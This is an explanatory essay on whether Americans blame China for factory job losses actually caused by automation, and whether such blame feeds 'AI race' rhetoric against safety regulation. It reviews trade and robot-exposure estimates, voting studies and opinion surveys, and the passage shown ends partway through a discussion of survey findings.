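# Blaming Foreign Rivals for Job Losses from Technology, and the Politics of the US-China AI Race

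## What the question asks: blame for lost jobs and fear of a foreign lead

Some people who lose work to new technology blame imports, immigrants or foreign firms instead, and politicians often encourage them. In the United States, China is a frequent target. It is also the rival in a newer argument that the two countries are racing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and that the United States will lose if it burdens its own companies with rules. The two ideas are different kinds of claim, though they are easy to confuse because both involve China. Whether the older one helps to spread the newer one is an open question.

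Keith Czika, a 62-year-old Ohioan, had worked for nearly 18 years in a brass-instrument factory when he learned that it was closing and that his job was going to China. In Layne's April 2026 Reuters report on the closure, he called China "an economic enemy of the United States". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, warned of a future loss in *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, a Biden-era statement from the Senate Commerce Committee. He said a federal regulatory scheme for AI "will cause the U.S. to lose our technological edge over China".

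Czika's complaint is an example of foreign blame, the claim that foreign rivals, firms or workers caused a harm at home. Anyone can check such a claim against what happened, and the evidence supports Czika's. The company's chief executive told workers that China would take over making the tubas, the sousaphones and some of the French horns, which were nearly everything the plant made. Blame is misattribution only when the accused did not cause the harm, or caused less of it than the accuser says.

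Cruz's warning is an example of race framing, which presents AI development as a contest that one country will win and others will lose. The warning is a set of forecasts, so nobody can check it against the record yet. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law scholar Abiri (2025) identifies three assumptions behind the case for racing without rules: that a lead, once won, will last; that regulation slows development; and that the extra speed does more for national security than the lost oversight would have done. Any of these could be wrong even if China were racing as hard as it could. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

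A person can blame foreign rivals for lost jobs without fearing a foreign lead in AI, or the reverse. A worker can want a tariff on Chinese goods and have no opinion about AI, and an investor can fear a Chinese lead in AI without objecting to Chinese imports. The two views may even lead to conflicting demands. Foreign blame leads to demands to keep foreign goods or workers out, or to keep factories at home. Race framing leads to demands to build and adopt AI faster, which could cause more displacement, meaning the loss of jobs or of the tasks that make them up.

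### Why foreigners are easier to blame than machines

Machines often take jobs in ways that are hard to see. A factory that buys better equipment may simply stop replacing workers who retire, while its output holds steady or grows. By contrast, when a plant moves abroad, it closes on a known day and everyone in town can name the country it went to, so it is natural to suppose that the country gained what the town lost.

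Blaming a foreign country also lets a candidate easily promise a remedy, such as a tariff or a border wall. Miller (2016), in the New York Times article *The long-term jobs killer is not China. It's automation*, called technology "not as convenient a villain as China or Mexico", partly because nobody has a clear way to stop it. The promised remedy may not work. A 20.4 percent tariff on Chinese-made brass instruments did not keep Czika's plant open. But voters would find it much harder to picture or want a law against efficiency than a tariff.

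Most people like technology. They buy it and use it every day, and few would go back to hand-sorted mail to save post office jobs. Many workers also think new equipment keeps their employer in business. A politician who attacks machines is therefore attacking something voters enjoy, and often American companies as well.

Leaders therefore have good reason to blame job losses on foreign causes and say little about technology. In the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised to bring jobs back by clamping down on trade, offshoring and immigration. That December, as Miller reported, he told a group of technology executives, "We want you to keep going with the incredible innovation." The explanations people hear for job losses do seem to affect the policies they support. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Rodrik and Di Tella (2019) found that Hillary Clinton supporters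 who had just read a news item about jobs moving abroad wanted as much import protection as Trump supporters who had read nothing about job losses.

The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz, whom Miller interviewed, put some of the responsibility on policy. He said that letting companies automate without helping the people they displace is "a recipe for blaming immigrants and trade and other things". If Katz is right, people should blame foreigners less in places with generous transfers, the taxes and benefits that move income from those who gain from a change to those who lose.

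These reasons explain why people so readily blame foreigners, but they apply just as well when foreigners really are responsible, so they are not evidence that the blame is mistaken.

### The three-step argument

The argument connecting lost jobs to AI policy has three steps. First, people blame foreigners for job losses caused by technology. Second, that blame makes them, and the politicians who want their votes, more likely to see AI as a contest with a foreign country. Third, safety regulation (binding duties on AI developers, such as testing, reporting, audits or liability) then looks like a handicap and loses support it would otherwise have had, which is a case of crowding out. Each claim could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

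To show misattribution, a researcher must show that machines did most of the harm to a group of people and that those same people blame foreigners. A poll in which laid-off workers complain about imports shows only the blame. The strongest evidence would come from people whose jobs imports could not replace, such as waiters or schoolteachers. If those among them at greatest risk from automation were also the most hostile to trade, foreign competition probably would not be the reason.

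Three findings would count against it. Trade might have caused the job losses after all. Foreign blame might be no more common among displaced workers than among their neighbors who vote the same way, which would point to party loyalty. Or displaced workers might blame somebody else, as some do. Miller spoke to a former factory worker in Indiana who said that a machine had overtaken the job, and to one in Ohio who lost his to a robot and said so. Czika was angry mainly at the American billionaire whose firm owned the plant. Nelson Vandermeer, a Michigan product designer who lost his job when the clockmaker Howard Miller closed, told Condon (2026), in *Republicans face midterm backlash from factory workers squeezed out of jobs*, that American tariffs were the cause. The company had been struggling before the tariffs because Americans had lost their taste for grandfather clocks, so Vandermeer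 may also have been overstating his case, though against a domestic target. A handful of interviews can't establish how common such answers are, but these show that displaced workers don't always blame foreign rivals.

The link from blame to race framing is harder to test. It would gain support if people who blame foreign countries for lost jobs were more receptive to talk of an AI race than people of the same party and education who do not. A better test would be an experiment in which some respondents read about jobs that went to China, others read something neutral, and all of them then say how much it matters that the United States beat China in AI. General distrust of China complicates both tests because it could lead people both to blame foreign countries and to accept the race framing, even if neither view influences the other.

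There are also other explanations for race framing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies and investors promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Many of the officials Abiri quotes talk about armies and surveillance and hardly mention factories. Abiri also finds similar rhetoric among leaders in Beijing, which American layoffs cannot explain. This evidence does not rule out a weaker version of the claim, in which companies and officials supply the story and old grievances about trade make voters readier to believe it. To test that version, researchers would have to study voters as well as companies and officials.

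The strongest evidence of crowding out would be a legislator or voter who favored a safety rule and gave it up because of China. People who use China as an argument against rules are much easier to find. Abiri collects many examples, including OpenAI's complaint to the federal government in 2025 that a patchwork of state AI laws risked "undermining America's leadership position". But Abiri also says that technology companies prefer freedom to accountability in any case. If a company would have opposed a rule anyway, citing China crowds out nothing unless it persuades somebody else.

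Finding that the same people support both the race and rules on AI would count against the claim. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said "I'm all for winning" and, in the same statement, asked for a bill on AI standards (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Rendall and colleagues also worry that a race would weaken safety practices as well as the rules about them. But companies facing real competition could cut corners even if no politician mentioned China, so careless development alone doesn't show that race framing had an effect.

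### What surveys and regressions can show

Much of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and attribute differences in their answers to the texts. Rodrik and Di Tella ran a large one online in the summer of 2018, paying Americans a dollar each to take part, and kept 5,685 responses. Everyone read a mock newspaper article about a garment factory. In the control group's version, nobody lost a job. In the other six, the plant was about to close, with the same effects on the local area, and only the reason differed: falling demand, labor-saving technology, bad management, or one of three kinds of move abroad. Respondents then said whether the government should do nothing, give money to the workers or restrict imports.

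The design is strong because chance alone decides which version of the article each person reads. Demand for import restrictions was 6 percentage points higher when the factory moved to Cambodia than when it moved to France. Nothing else differed between these two versions, so the choice of country must explain the gap, apart from chance differences between the groups.

However, this design cannot show whom respondents would have blamed on their own, because the article tells them what caused the closure. Support for tariffs is also a poor measure of blame. Respondents who read that technology had closed the plant still wanted more import protection than the control group did, perhaps because some people see a tariff as a way to help any plant in trouble, whatever the cause.

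Researchers have also tested whether correcting people changes their minds. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research center at Harvard, reported on three experiments in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation. Their opposition to globalization did not fall. This could mean that their opposition never came from ignorance about automation, or that a short text is too weak to change a belief people have held for years.

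Researchers have also begun to compare AI and trade. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used a conjoint experiment with 6,000 respondents to study whether AI might set off a backlash like the one against globalization. In this kind of experiment, people judge descriptions that vary at random in several features at once, such as the number of jobs lost and the effect on prices, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's judgments.

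Random assignment makes the groups in all these studies comparable with one another, but it does not make them representative of the country. Rodrik and Di Tella's respondents were 37 years old on average, compared with 46.5 in the American sample of the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. About a third of their respondents had no college degree, compared with nearly two-thirds of the survey's sample. They also answered within minutes of reading, so the experiment cannot establish how long such an effect lasts or whether it survives a campaign in which the other side responds.

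To learn about real losses and real votes, researchers turn to regressions on local exposure. A regression is a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with another while holding other measured things fixed. Exposure here means how hard a national change should hit a place, given what people there do for a living. Suppose that a tenth of a county's workers make furniture, and that imports of furniture rise nationwide by $20,000 for each American furniture worker. The county's exposure from furniture is a tenth of $20,000, or $2,000 per worker, and adding up the same product for every industry gives the total. The researcher then estimates something like this:

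change in the county's vote = a + b × exposure + other traits of the county + error

The number of interest is b, the change in the vote that goes with each extra unit of exposure. The method works because a county has little influence over national imports, so two counties can be much alike except that one happened to make furniture and the other cement. Using robots instead of imports gives a measure of exposure to automation, and a researcher can try to separate the two effects by including both measures in the same regression. This is difficult where the same industries bought robots and lost sales to imports at the same time.

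Even a convincing estimate of b does not show whom voters blame, because ballots record their choices but not their reasons. It also describes places rather than individuals. A county may swing toward a candidate because laid-off workers changed their votes, because their neighbors did, or because some of the laid-off moved away. An average can also hide opposite reactions. Baccini and Weymouth argue that different groups may interpret the same factory job losses differently, with some white voters responding to a threat to their group's standing.

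Neither method is much help for studying a legislature, where a few hundred people vote on bills that differ in many ways at once. Researchers have to check the record for who backed a rule before the China argument came up, who changed sides afterward, and what else changed in the meantime.

Each of the nine cases provides evidence on at least one of the three claims. The first five are the fall in American factory jobs after 2000; surveys and experiments on whom people blame for lost work; an experiment about an auto plant; the US port dispute of 2024 and 2025; and AI layoffs, along with the blame people have put on foreign workers. The other four are the arrival of the China argument in American AI policy; the fight over state AI laws in 2025 and 2026; polls and message tests that set China against safety rules; and the dispute in autumn 2026 over slowing AI development.

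## American factory jobs after 2000: what imports did, what machines did, and how voters responded

American factories employed 17.0 million people in 1991 and 17.1 million in 2000, but only 11.4 million in 2011, a third fewer than in 2000. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of American manufacturing imports rose from 10.9 percent that year to 23.1 percent in 2011, according to *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016). The timing made Chinese imports an obvious explanation for the job losses, but factories also kept buying machines in those years, and Miller argued in a 2016 article that the long-term cause was automation, not China. How wrong it was to blame China depends on how many jobs were lost to each cause.

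### Measuring the China shock

Economists call the fast growth of Chinese exports in the 1990s and 2000s the China shock. It was a trade shock, meaning a sudden rise in import competition that hits some industries and places much harder than others. In 2007 dollars, American imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, while American exports to China grew to only $57 billion.

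The best-known estimate of the damage from Chinese imports comes from *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013). It divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where people live and travel to work, and compares zones that faced a lot of new Chinese competition between 1990 and 2007 with zones that faced little.

To measure that competition, they applied the arithmetic of the earlier furniture example to 397 manufacturing industries:

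zone's exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of the industry's US jobs × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ all workers in the zone

A commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports depended mostly on which goods it made. The size of its manufacturing sector explains less than a quarter of the differences in exposure. By 2007 China supplied more than 40 percent of American imports of luggage, rubber footwear and toys, so towns that made those goods faced heavy competition, while towns that made cement faced very little. Among large zones, San Jose and Providence faced the most competition, and New Orleans and Orlando were among those that faced the least.

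Using American imports directly can understate the harm they do to jobs. If Americans want more furniture, they buy more from China and more from North Carolina, so imports and local jobs rise together and the imports look harmless. To correct for this, Autor and colleagues looked at what eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Denmark, bought from China over the same years, and kept only the part of American import growth that those purchases could predict. A rise in furniture demand confined to the United States would not increase Danish imports, whereas a leap in Chinese productivity would increase imports everywhere. Economists call this an instrumental variable approach. The correction more than tripled the estimated harm from imports.

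By this estimate, each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people employed in factories by about 0.6 percentage points. Exposure rose by $1,140 per worker in the 1990s and by a further $1,839 between 2000 and 2007. These increases imply losses of 0.68 points in the 1990s and 1.10 points between 2000 and 2007, compared with actual declines of 2.07 and 2.00 points. Chinese imports would therefore account for 44 percent of the decline over the whole period, and 55 percent of it after 2000.

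Autor and colleagues thought that might be too high, because about half of the variation in import growth came from American demand, which probably harms factories less than a surge in Chinese supply does. Counting only the supply-driven half lowers the share to 21 percent, or 1.53 million factory jobs, of which 982,000 were lost after 2000.

Autor and colleagues checked whether the zones that later faced Chinese competition were already in decline, which would make the imports only a symptom. They found no consistent sign of this in the 1970s and 1980s. They could not rule out that some new technology had weakened labor-intensive industries in all rich countries at once and let Chinese imports in. But they doubted it, because productivity in Chinese manufacturing was growing by about 8 percent a year, roughly twice the American rate.

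A second weakness is harder to fix. The method measures only how much worse one zone did than another. To estimate a national total from that, researchers have to assume that jobs lost in Providence, for example, did not reappear in Orlando.

Autor and colleagues found no significant movement of people out of the zones that imports hit, but they did find more unemployment and more people who had stopped looking for work. They also found higher spending on public benefits. Disability payments per person rose by more than thirty times as much as payments under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program Congress designed to support workers who lose their jobs to trade. That fits Katz's complaint, made about automation, that the country did little to help people adjust.

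Acemoglu and colleagues extended the count to 1999–2011, using two methods. From national industry data, they estimated that Chinese competition directly eliminated 560,000 factory jobs. The estimate rises to 985,000 when it includes factories that sold parts and materials to the ones that shrank, and to about 2.0 million with suppliers outside manufacturing. They also compared commuting zones, which let them include losses at the local shops and services where factory workers had spent their wages. By that method, they estimated a loss of 2.4 million jobs across the whole economy.

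### Measuring exposure to robots

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applied almost the same design to industrial robots, in the same 722 zones and over the same period, 1990 to 2007. It used a definition of industrial robots as machines that work without a human operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. This definition excludes cranes and textile looms, because each does only one task or needs an operator.

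They began with the number of robots in each of 19 industries. For each industry they calculated:

robot growth = (robots added ÷ workers in 1990) − (growth in output × robots per worker at the start)

Acemoglu and Restrepo made this subtraction to capture only advances in what robots can do, since an industry that doubles its output would need twice the robots even if robots had not improved. They then weighted each industry's figure by its share of the zone's jobs in 1970, long before most of the robots arrived, and added up the results.

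The robot counts came from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all of which were ahead of the United States in robotics. An American carmaker might buy robots because its union had won a large raise, and that raise could eliminate jobs by itself. Wage bargaining in Detroit doesn't affect robot use in Swedish factories, so the European counts are a better guide to what the technology had made possible.

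The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, or 120,000 machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and its wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other zones. Their estimate of the national employment loss is smaller, at 0.2 points, or about 400,000 jobs (3.3 per robot), because robots also make goods cheaper for buyers everywhere and send profits to owners who live elsewhere. (The figure of 5.6 that others still cite is from the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017).) The national estimate deserves less confidence than the local one because it depends on a model that assumes, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30 percent.

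Robots and Chinese imports mostly affected different industries, so the difficulty mentioned earlier, of separating two shocks that hit the same factories at the same time, is less serious than it might seem. Carmakers, plastics firms and metalworkers bought most of the robots, while clothing and furniture makers bought few. Within manufacturing, industries that added more robots tended to face less new competition from China. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of the effect of robots hardly changed when they accounted for Chinese imports.

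The car industry complicates the robot estimates. It used 38 percent of American robots, and differences in how many people it employed explain two-thirds of the variation in robot exposure between commuting zones. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated cars from other industries, the estimates for the two were about the same. Still, a map of robot exposure looks much like a map of the car industry, which also matters for the evidence on votes.

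### Imports and robots side by side

Both pairs of estimates cover 1990 to 2007, so we can use them in one calculation, starting with the total shortfall in factory jobs. Factory employment as a share of the working-age population fell by 2.07 percentage points in the 1990s and by 2.00 points from 2000 to 2007. The mainland United States had an average of 168 million working-age people in the first period and 187 million in the second, so the shortfall was about 3.5 million jobs and then another 3.7 million, or 7.2 million altogether. The number of people working in factories fell by only about 3 million. The rest of the shortfall is jobs that factories would have added if their employment had grown with the population.

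The cautious estimate of jobs lost to imports is 1.53 million, and the larger one (the 44 percent) is 3.2 million. The 400,000 jobs lost to robots include jobs at shops, building firms and hairdressers that lost customers. Factories account for 0.16 points of the 0.45-point local fall in employment, or a little over a third. Applying that share to the 400,000 gives about 140,000 factory jobs.

| Factory jobs, 1990–2007 | Millions | Share of the shortfall |
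|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 7.2 | 100% |
| Chinese imports, cautious estimate | 1.5 | 21% |
| Chinese imports, larger estimate | 3.2 | 44% |
| Robots | 0.14 | 2% |
| Neither, using the cautious import estimate | 5.5 | 77% |
| Neither, using the larger import estimate | 3.9 | 54% |

Imports eliminated at least ten times as many factory jobs as robots did. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the robot estimate accounts for benefits to the rest of the country and the import estimates do not. Using the local robot estimate instead would nearly double the robots' share, to just under 4 percent, but imports would still account for far more of the losses. The gap is much narrower for total employment, where Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the local effect of Chinese imports was 2.5 times that of robots.

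The findings for the later period are similar. Between 1999 and 2011 the number of factory workers fell by 5.8 million. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute 985,000 of the lost jobs to Chinese competition and its effects on suppliers, and robots account for perhaps 150,000 more. That leaves four-fifths of the fall unexplained.

That remainder includes the effects of the recession of 2007 to 2009, trade with countries other than China, and people spending more of their money on services, so it can't all be called automation. Machines other than robots must also account for some of it, since a loom that replaces ten weavers doesn't count as a robot. Autor and colleagues found that factory employment fell faster in zones where more people did routine work, which computers can take over most easily. But Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for job losses from investment in computers and other capital equipment,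 and found none. Nobody has measured the contribution of machines in general as carefully as these two teams measured imports and robots.

A factory worker who blamed China for job losses after 2000 had a reasonable case, though it was wrong to hold China responsible for all or nearly all of them. Blaming robots alone would have been a larger mistake. A national average is also a poor guide to any one person's case. A welder in a Michigan car plant who blamed China was more likely to be wrong than a toy factory worker who did.

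### The claim that productivity explains almost everything

By contrast, a much-quoted estimate by Hicks and Devaraj (2015), economists at Ball State University in Indiana, attributed almost 88 percent of recent factory job losses to productivity growth. It appeared in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*. In a column for the university, Hicks put the figure at 87 percent for the decade from 2000 and said that trade deficits explained almost none of the losses. If they are right, nearly all the blame that fell on foreigners was misplaced.

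They used an accounting method, calculating how many people factories would have employed if output per worker had stayed at its 2000 level. That number was far higher than actual employment, and they attributed the difference to productivity growth.

A small example shows how dividing job losses between imports and productivity can go wrong. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 100 chairs a year. Later, each worker makes one and a half chairs, and the factory employs 70 people to make 105. Shoppers also buy 45 imported chairs that they would otherwise have bought from the factory. Without the productivity growth, the factory would need 105 workers to make its 105 chairs, so productivity explains the whole loss. But without the imports, the factory would sell 150 chairs and need 100 workers, so imports also explain the whole loss. Both calculations are correct, but neither can settle which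 cause matters, because the answer depends on what one assumes stayed the same.

Campbell (2017), in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, a blog post that borrows its title from the report, applied the same calculation to 1987 to 2000. Without productivity growth, factory employment would have risen by 60 percent in those years. It barely changed, because Americans bought enough additional goods to offset the productivity growth. Productivity growth, if anything, slowed after 2000, so it is a poor explanation for the sudden collapse in jobs. This seems to me the decisive objection to the 88 percent figure, at least as an account of why the jobs disappeared when they did.

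Others argued that the number understated the effect of trade. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (2012), a Washington think tank, had already criticized economists for being far too relaxed about the loss of 5.7 million factory jobs in the 2000s, a steeper proportional fall than in the Great Depression. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, called the productivity explanation a misperception and attributed the loss of 3.6 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 to growing trade deficits. That figure covers trade with every country, so it should exceed the estimates for China. But it also exceeds the total fall in factory employment over those years, which was about 3.2 million on the count used above, so it could be right only if something else was adding factory jobs at the same time.

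In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018), Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, a labor research center in Michigan, argued that the apparent boom in factory output came largely from the computer industry. Government statisticians adjust output for quality, so if a plant makes 1,000 computers this year and 1,000 that are twice as fast next year, the statistics may record nearly double the output. Measured output per worker then soars, although the plant has not automated anything or laid anyone off. Computers and electronics employ a small part of the factory workforce, but their measured output grew fast enough to raise the average for all manufacturing. Output in the rest of manufacturing grew slowly, so the average is weak evidence of why a furniture plant closed.

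According to the Upjohn Institute's *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment*, Houseman said at an event on her research that industries competing directly with Chinese imports had lost many jobs. Where firms could easily automate tasks, she said, the kinds of jobs had changed but their number had not. She added that robots were still too few to explain more than a tiny share of the losses, which is consistent with the calculation above.

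Imports can also raise productivity. When they close the least efficient plants, average productivity goes up. A firm may buy machines because Chinese competition has forced it to cut costs. An accounting exercise based only on output per worker attributes both changes to productivity, even though imports caused them, so some of the 88 percent is probably due to the China shock.

### Exports, and whether places and people recovered

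In *US Exports and Employment*, Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019) estimated the effect of American exports alongside that of Chinese imports, and found that the jobs gained from selling to the rest of the world roughly offset the jobs lost to China. Autor and colleagues had tried subtracting exports to China from their own measure, but their estimates changed little because China bought so little. Counting exports to every country, as Feenstra and colleagues did, makes a much larger difference.

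Their result weakens the claim that trade as a whole emptied American factories, but it does much less to weaken the complaint of someone who lost a job to imports. The plant that expands to serve foreign customers may be a thousand miles from the one that closed and may require different skills. Since few people moved, a national total near zero can hide a large loss in one town and a large gain in another.

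*Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors, uses records that follow individual workers and their employers from 2000 to 2019. In the places that the China shock hit, total employment more than recovered after 2010, but manufacturing employment did not recover, and the share of residents with a job stayed low.

The new jobs in the recovery were in health care, schools, shops and hotels, and many paid poorly. They went largely to young adults starting work and immigrants taking their first American job, and few went to former factory workers. Most former factory workers stayed in town and did not make up their lost earnings.

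An older worker in such a town would have seen the factory close and then newcomers, some of them foreign-born, fill the jobs that replaced it. That could have turned a grievance about imports into one about immigrants, though employment records cannot show whether it did.

### How exposed places voted

If imports did take jobs, then voters who turned against trade in the places that lost them were responding to a real effect of trade. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, used the same measure of exposure to study American elections from 2000 to 2016. Counties that faced more Chinese competition shifted toward the Republican candidate for president. In congressional races, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where white residents were a minority became more likely to elect a liberal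 Democrat. Autor and his coauthors called their evidence strong but not definitive.

The same economic harm pushed different voters toward politicians who explained it in very different ways. This agrees with Baccini and Weymouth's point about how groups interpret the same losses, and it suggests that local politics helps determine whom people blame.

Robots are a more revealing test than imports, because voting against trade does nothing to stop automation. *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compared the 2016 vote across local labor markets and found that Donald Trump did better where firms had adopted more robots, even after allowing for imports and offshoring. It estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot exposure had not grown in the years just before the election. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes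 combined, so almost anything that moved a few voters, including a small effect from robots, could have decided the result.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found something similar in Europe. Their study, *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, covers individuals instead of regions, in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A man who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a van would appear in a survey as a driver, so they predicted each person's occupation from traits such as age, sex and education. To measure exposure to robots, they combined this prediction with how easily machines could do each occupation and how fast the country was adding robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the study accounted for hostility to immigrants and the effects of globalization.

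Voters may have punished foreigners for jobs that robots took, but at least four other explanations would also fit the results of these two studies.

People who wanted a change after eight years of Democratic government may simply have voted against the party in power. Neither major candidate in 2016 proposed to stop robots, so voters who knew that robots had taken their jobs might still have preferred the candidate who promised to bring factories back. Rodrik and Di Tella's respondents wanted more import protection even after reading that technology had closed a plant.

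Lower turnout is another possible explanation. In *Robots, China and Polls*, Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues (2021) found that in American counties from 2000 to 2016, one more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout in presidential elections by 0.64 percentage points, while Chinese imports did not lower it. Suppose 100 people in a county vote and split evenly between the parties, and at the next election four discouraged Democrats stay home. The Republican share rises from 50 to 52 percent although nobody has changed their mind about trade or China. Robots would appear to have moved the county to the right, even if no one there blamed foreigners.

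Chugunova and colleagues also ran an online experiment to explore why automation and imports might affect voting differently. People who read about layoffs caused by automation thought them more inevitable than layoffs caused by imports, and thought the federal government less able to do anything about them. People who feel this way may see little point in voting, so automation could lead some of the workers it hurts to stay home rather than turn to nationalism.

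The last difficulty is that robot exposure in the United States closely follows car making, so a study of robots and votes is partly a study of car towns. People in those towns had also long objected to Mexican plants, and Trump attacked carmakers for building there. Voters there could have reacted to the campaign, or to jobs that really had gone to Mexico, and a regression could still attribute the effect to robots. Controls for trade help only to the extent that they measure what people in those towns were worried about.

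The voting studies support the conclusion that places and people who lost out to robots moved, on average, toward candidates and parties hostile to foreign goods or foreign workers. Voters blaming foreigners for jobs lost to machines would produce that pattern, but so would protest voting, a limited choice of candidates, or lower turnout on one side, and we can't tell from election returns which of these caused it.

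## Surveys and experiments on whom people blame for job losses

To learn why people voted as they did, researchers have to ask them. Some have surveyed Americans about what threatens jobs. Others have tested whether people whose jobs could be automated are more hostile to foreign trade, or have shown people a news story about a layoff and varied the stated cause.

### What people name as the threat

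In 2016, the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, asked a representative sample to name the country's most important problem. Only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology, according to Wu (2022), in *Misattributed Blame*. Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate that year who acknowledged automation as a challenge, and her campaign website mentioned it only six times during the whole election.

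When pollsters ask, people say they expect machines to take jobs, but most don't expect to lose their own. In a 2016 Pew Research Center poll that Wu cites, two-thirds of Americans expected that within fifty years machines would do much of the work people do now. Four-fifths of that group thought their own jobs would still exist.

In September and October 2017, Northeastern University and the polling company Gallup asked 3,297 adults by mail whether immigration and offshoring or "new technology, automation, robots, or artificial intelligence" posed the greater threat to American jobs over the next decade. Fifty-eight percent chose technology and 42 percent chose immigration and offshoring. Because the technology option grouped AI with other technologies, the survey doesn't show how many people considered AI alone the greater threat.

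Blue-collar workers, the people most often accused of wrongly blaming foreigners, chose technology about as often (59 percent) as white-collar workers (62 percent). Party made a much bigger difference, with Democrats choosing technology by 67 to 33 and Republicans splitting almost evenly. (Gallup printed the Republican figures as both 48 to 52 and 52 to 48.) Workers were also about twice as likely to worry about losing their own job to technology (23 percent) as to an immigrant (12 percent), though among Republican workers the two worries were about equally common.

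These answers can be reconciled with *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (Mutz 2021), which found that as of 2018 public discussion attributed the loss of manufacturing jobs mainly to trade. Mutz studied factory jobs that had already gone, while Gallup asked about all jobs over the next ten years. Someone could believe that Chinese competition closed furniture plants and that robots will replace warehouse workers. The belief about the past would be roughly right, since imports eliminated far more factory jobs than robots did between 1990 and 2007.

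The form of a question also affects the answers. Gallup's respondents had to pick one of two threats and could not answer "both" or "bad management", whereas an open question lets people say whatever is on their minds. On trade, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Public Opinion on U.S. Trade Policy* reports that open-ended answers are more ambivalent and more negative than the widely cited closed questions suggest. So the Gallup result and the three answers in 3,650 are compatible. Many Americans believe that machines threaten jobs, but almost none of them treat it as a political issue until they are asked about it.

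### Whether workers at risk from machines turn against trade

Unlike these figures, Wu's study connects people's opinions to their own risk from automation. Wu argues that people at risk feel insecure and blame foreigners, so the workers at greatest risk should be the most hostile to immigration, trade and offshoring.

The ANES has no ready-made measure of occupation detailed enough for this, but it asks people to describe their work and main duties. Wu read 2,701 of these descriptions and matched 2,652 to the federal government's list of detailed occupations. For example, Wu classified a person who wrote "server, wait tables" as a waiter. A person who wrote only that they taught special education fit four occupations, so Wu gave them the average risk of the four.

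Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published the risk scores in 2017. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read detailed task lists for 70 occupations and judged whether a computer could do each job. An algorithm trained on those judgments then estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that a computer could do each of the other jobs. Work that needs creativity, dexterity or social skill scored low, so a fashion designer had a much lower score than a court clerk. The scores reflect what seemed automatable in the 2010s, so they suit a survey from 2016 but would be a poor guide to which jobs AI threatens now.

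Wu also used a measure of how automated each occupation already was, from a survey sponsored by the Labor Department. The two measures are almost unrelated. Air traffic controllers, for example, have long relied on computers, but computers are unlikely to replace them soon.

Wu then estimated how automation risk related to wanting less immigration, opposing new free trade agreements, and wanting the government to discourage companies from moving work abroad. The estimates control for workers' education, age, sex, income, party, nationalism and attitude to other ethnic groups. They also control for how easily a worker's job could move abroad, how much their industry competed with imports, and how many immigrants lived in their congressional district.

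Workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose trade agreements. The estimates, in log odds, are 0.46 for immigration and 0.32 for trade. If 30 percent of people in jobs no computer could do oppose new trade agreements, the trade estimate implies that about 37 percent of otherwise similar people would oppose them if a computer could certainly do their jobs. On immigration, going from the safest job to the riskiest has about the same effect as moving one and a half points toward the Republican end of the standard seven-point party scale.

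Before Wu controlled for other differences between workers, both estimates were roughly twice as large, at 0.82 and 0.75. About half of the raw relationship therefore came from things other than automation risk, and unmeasured traits could account for some of the rest. Automation risk made no detectable difference to opinions on moving work abroad. There was little disagreement to explain, since 70 percent of respondents wanted the government to discourage the practice and only 4 percent wanted it encouraged.

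Workers in occupations that already relied heavily on automation were, if anything, friendlier to free trade. Wu attributes this to their having kept their jobs, often in firms that machines had made more competitive. To find people who might have lost out, Wu looked at about 990 respondents who had once had a job but were now unemployed or out of the labor force. Among them, people from heavily automated occupations were more opposed to both trade and immigration, consistent with Wu's argument. But the ANES does not follow the same people over time, so Wu could not tell who had lost a job to a machine and who had retired.

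Wu repeated the analysis for about 1,100 workers whose jobs imports could not replace, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The relationship was at least as strong, with estimates of 0.50 for immigration, 0.35 for trade and 0.55 for moving work abroad. All three were now statistically distinguishable from zero.

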